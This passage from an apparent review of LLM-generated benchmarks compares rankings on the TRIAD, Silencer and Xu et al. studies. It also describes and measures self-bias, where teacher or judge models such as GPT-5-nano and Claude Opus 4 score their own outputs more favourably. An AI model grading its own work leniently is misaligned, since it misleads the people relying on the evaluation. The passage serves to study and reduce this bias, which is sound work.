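The paper reports similar trends on generated and human-written questions but doesn't calculate a rank correlation, though its published scores are enough to calculate one. The table compares the four embedding models on MuSiQue's documents. Recall is the share of gold evidence that the search found, and correctness is a model judge's rating of the answers, from 0 to 1.

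| Embedding model | Recall, generated | Recall, MuSiQue's own | Correctness, generated | Correctness, MuSiQue's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Embedding-002 | 0.967 | 0.772 | 0.440 | 0.323 |
| Google Embedding-001 | 0.946 | 0.629 | 0.459 | 0.299 |
| BGE-small | 0.931 | 0.541 | 0.449 | 0.269 |
| MiniLM | 0.247 | 0.105 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

The two rankings are identical for recall (tau = 1), but for correctness tau is only 0.33. Embedding-002 does better than the standard BGE-small on MuSiQue's own questions and slightly worse on the generated ones. On HotpotQA's documents, tau is 1 for recall and 0.67 for correctness.

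MiniLM is far behind the other three components on every measure, so generated and human-written questions must agree on the ranking of the three pairs, out of six, that include it. The generated questions are therefore useful for identifying a very poor component, but less useful for choosing among the other three, whose correctness scores differ by at most 0.019 on the generated MuSiQue set.

The three language models ranked in the same order by correctness on all four question sets, with GPT-5-nano first. But GPT-5-nano was also the judge, so it may have favored its own answers. Its lead over Gemini was 0.105 on MuSiQue's own questions but only 0.010 on the generated ones.

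Generated and human-written questions differed most in retrieval. On HotpotQA's documents, the standard setup's recall was 0.910 for generated questions and 0.194 for HotpotQA's own. This is probably because TRIAD groups similar passages, so a question about their shared topic resembles all of the evidence and a single search can find it.

The advantage extends beyond the embedding model that chose the passages. TRIAD grouped them with BGE-small, but both Google models had even higher recall on the resulting questions. The advantage also extends to TRIAD's composition (bridge) questions, although these are supposed to need two searches. Averaged over TRIAD's results, a single search found about 79% of the evidence for these questions, compared with 88% for comparison questions. A benchmark like this may therefore understate the benefit of a system that searches in several steps.

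The figure of 0.194 may also be too low. The same setup had a recall of 0.541 on MuSiQue, which its builders designed to be harder than HotpotQA. TRIAD counts a retrieved passage only if its text exactly matches the gold passage, so small differences in formatting could have caused some of the misses.

### When the teacher is also a contestant

If the teacher model is one of the systems being tested, the benchmark may favor it, an effect called self-bias. To measure this, *Silencer* first divides a model's score on each benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models, which adjusts for differences in difficulty. It then subtracts the result on a human-written benchmark from the result on the benchmark the model generated.

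Suppose a model scores 84% on questions it generated, and the reference models average 70% on them. Its relative score is 84/70, or 1.2. If it scores 66% on human-written questions and the reference models average 60%, its relative score there is 1.1. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.1.

Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general language understanding. These questions were neither multi-hop nor based on documents. To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of the benchmark at a time. When they kept the human questions but used the model's own answers as the key, the bias was 0.092 in mathematics. It was only 0.021 when the model merely rephrased human questions, and 0.025 when it chose what to ask about. (OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in the last test.)

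Wrong reference answers may have a smaller effect when the teacher can copy an answer from a document, since it is less likely to make a mistake than when solving a mathematics problem. The study doesn't test this.

*Silencer* tries four remedies. The models share their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and revise their reference answers after seeing other models' answers. The pipeline also combines questions from several teachers and gives more weight to those whose results agree best with the combined set. The table shows the results in mathematics.

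| Version | Self-bias | Pearson correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, no remedies | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| First three remedies | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Questions from several teachers, equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Questions from several teachers, adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Combining teachers had by far the largest effect, and weighting them equally was enough to get most of it. Each model is now tested mainly on questions written by other models. Using all four remedies together took about 30% more tokens.

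Reference answers can still be wrong when self-bias is near zero. The remedies raised the accuracy of the mathematics answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. Combining teachers mostly spreads out the remaining errors, so no single model benefits as much from them. Errors that all the teachers share would remain.

The results of Gill and colleagues are consistent with this account. GPT-4 Turbo wrote their questions, but people supplied the answers. On CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo scored 3 points higher on the generated questions than on the originals, while the other four models gained about 8 points on average. On DROP, its gain was close to the average. The comparison is small, but it shows no clear advantage for GPT-4 Turbo when people supply the answers.

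### When the teacher also grades the answers

Self-bias can also arise without reference answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied it mainly in machine translation, which involves no multi-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each language pair. All three models translated every text, and each model then graded the translations of the texts it had written.

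The table shows each model's average rank when translating from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. A lower number is better.

| Model ranked | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the others' benchmarks, so a negative number means that the model favors itself. Self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2, or −0.550, for Claude, −0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.261 for Gemini. The other models' rankings have biases of their own, so self-bias measures self-preference relative to those rankings, not distance from the true order.

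The researchers replaced each model's grades with scores from an independent translation metric to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading them. The bias shrank to −0.093 for Claude, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.124 for Gemini. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading its own work, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the texts it wrote.

Each model's texts, even on different topics, resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, some were also badly repetitive. Xu and colleagues found that each model translated its own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced this self-bias but did not eliminate it, and the effect differed between models. Xu and colleagues also recommend generating texts in languages that the models know well, so lack of variety is probably a weaker cause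 of self-bias in an English benchmark. Grading could still be a problem, since they also found self-bias in open-ended chatbot tasks.

When multi-hop questions have short answers, a program can often compare the solver's answer with the reference, which avoids bias in grading. If answers vary in wording and a builder needs a model to judge them, the judge should come from a different model family than the teacher and the systems being compared.
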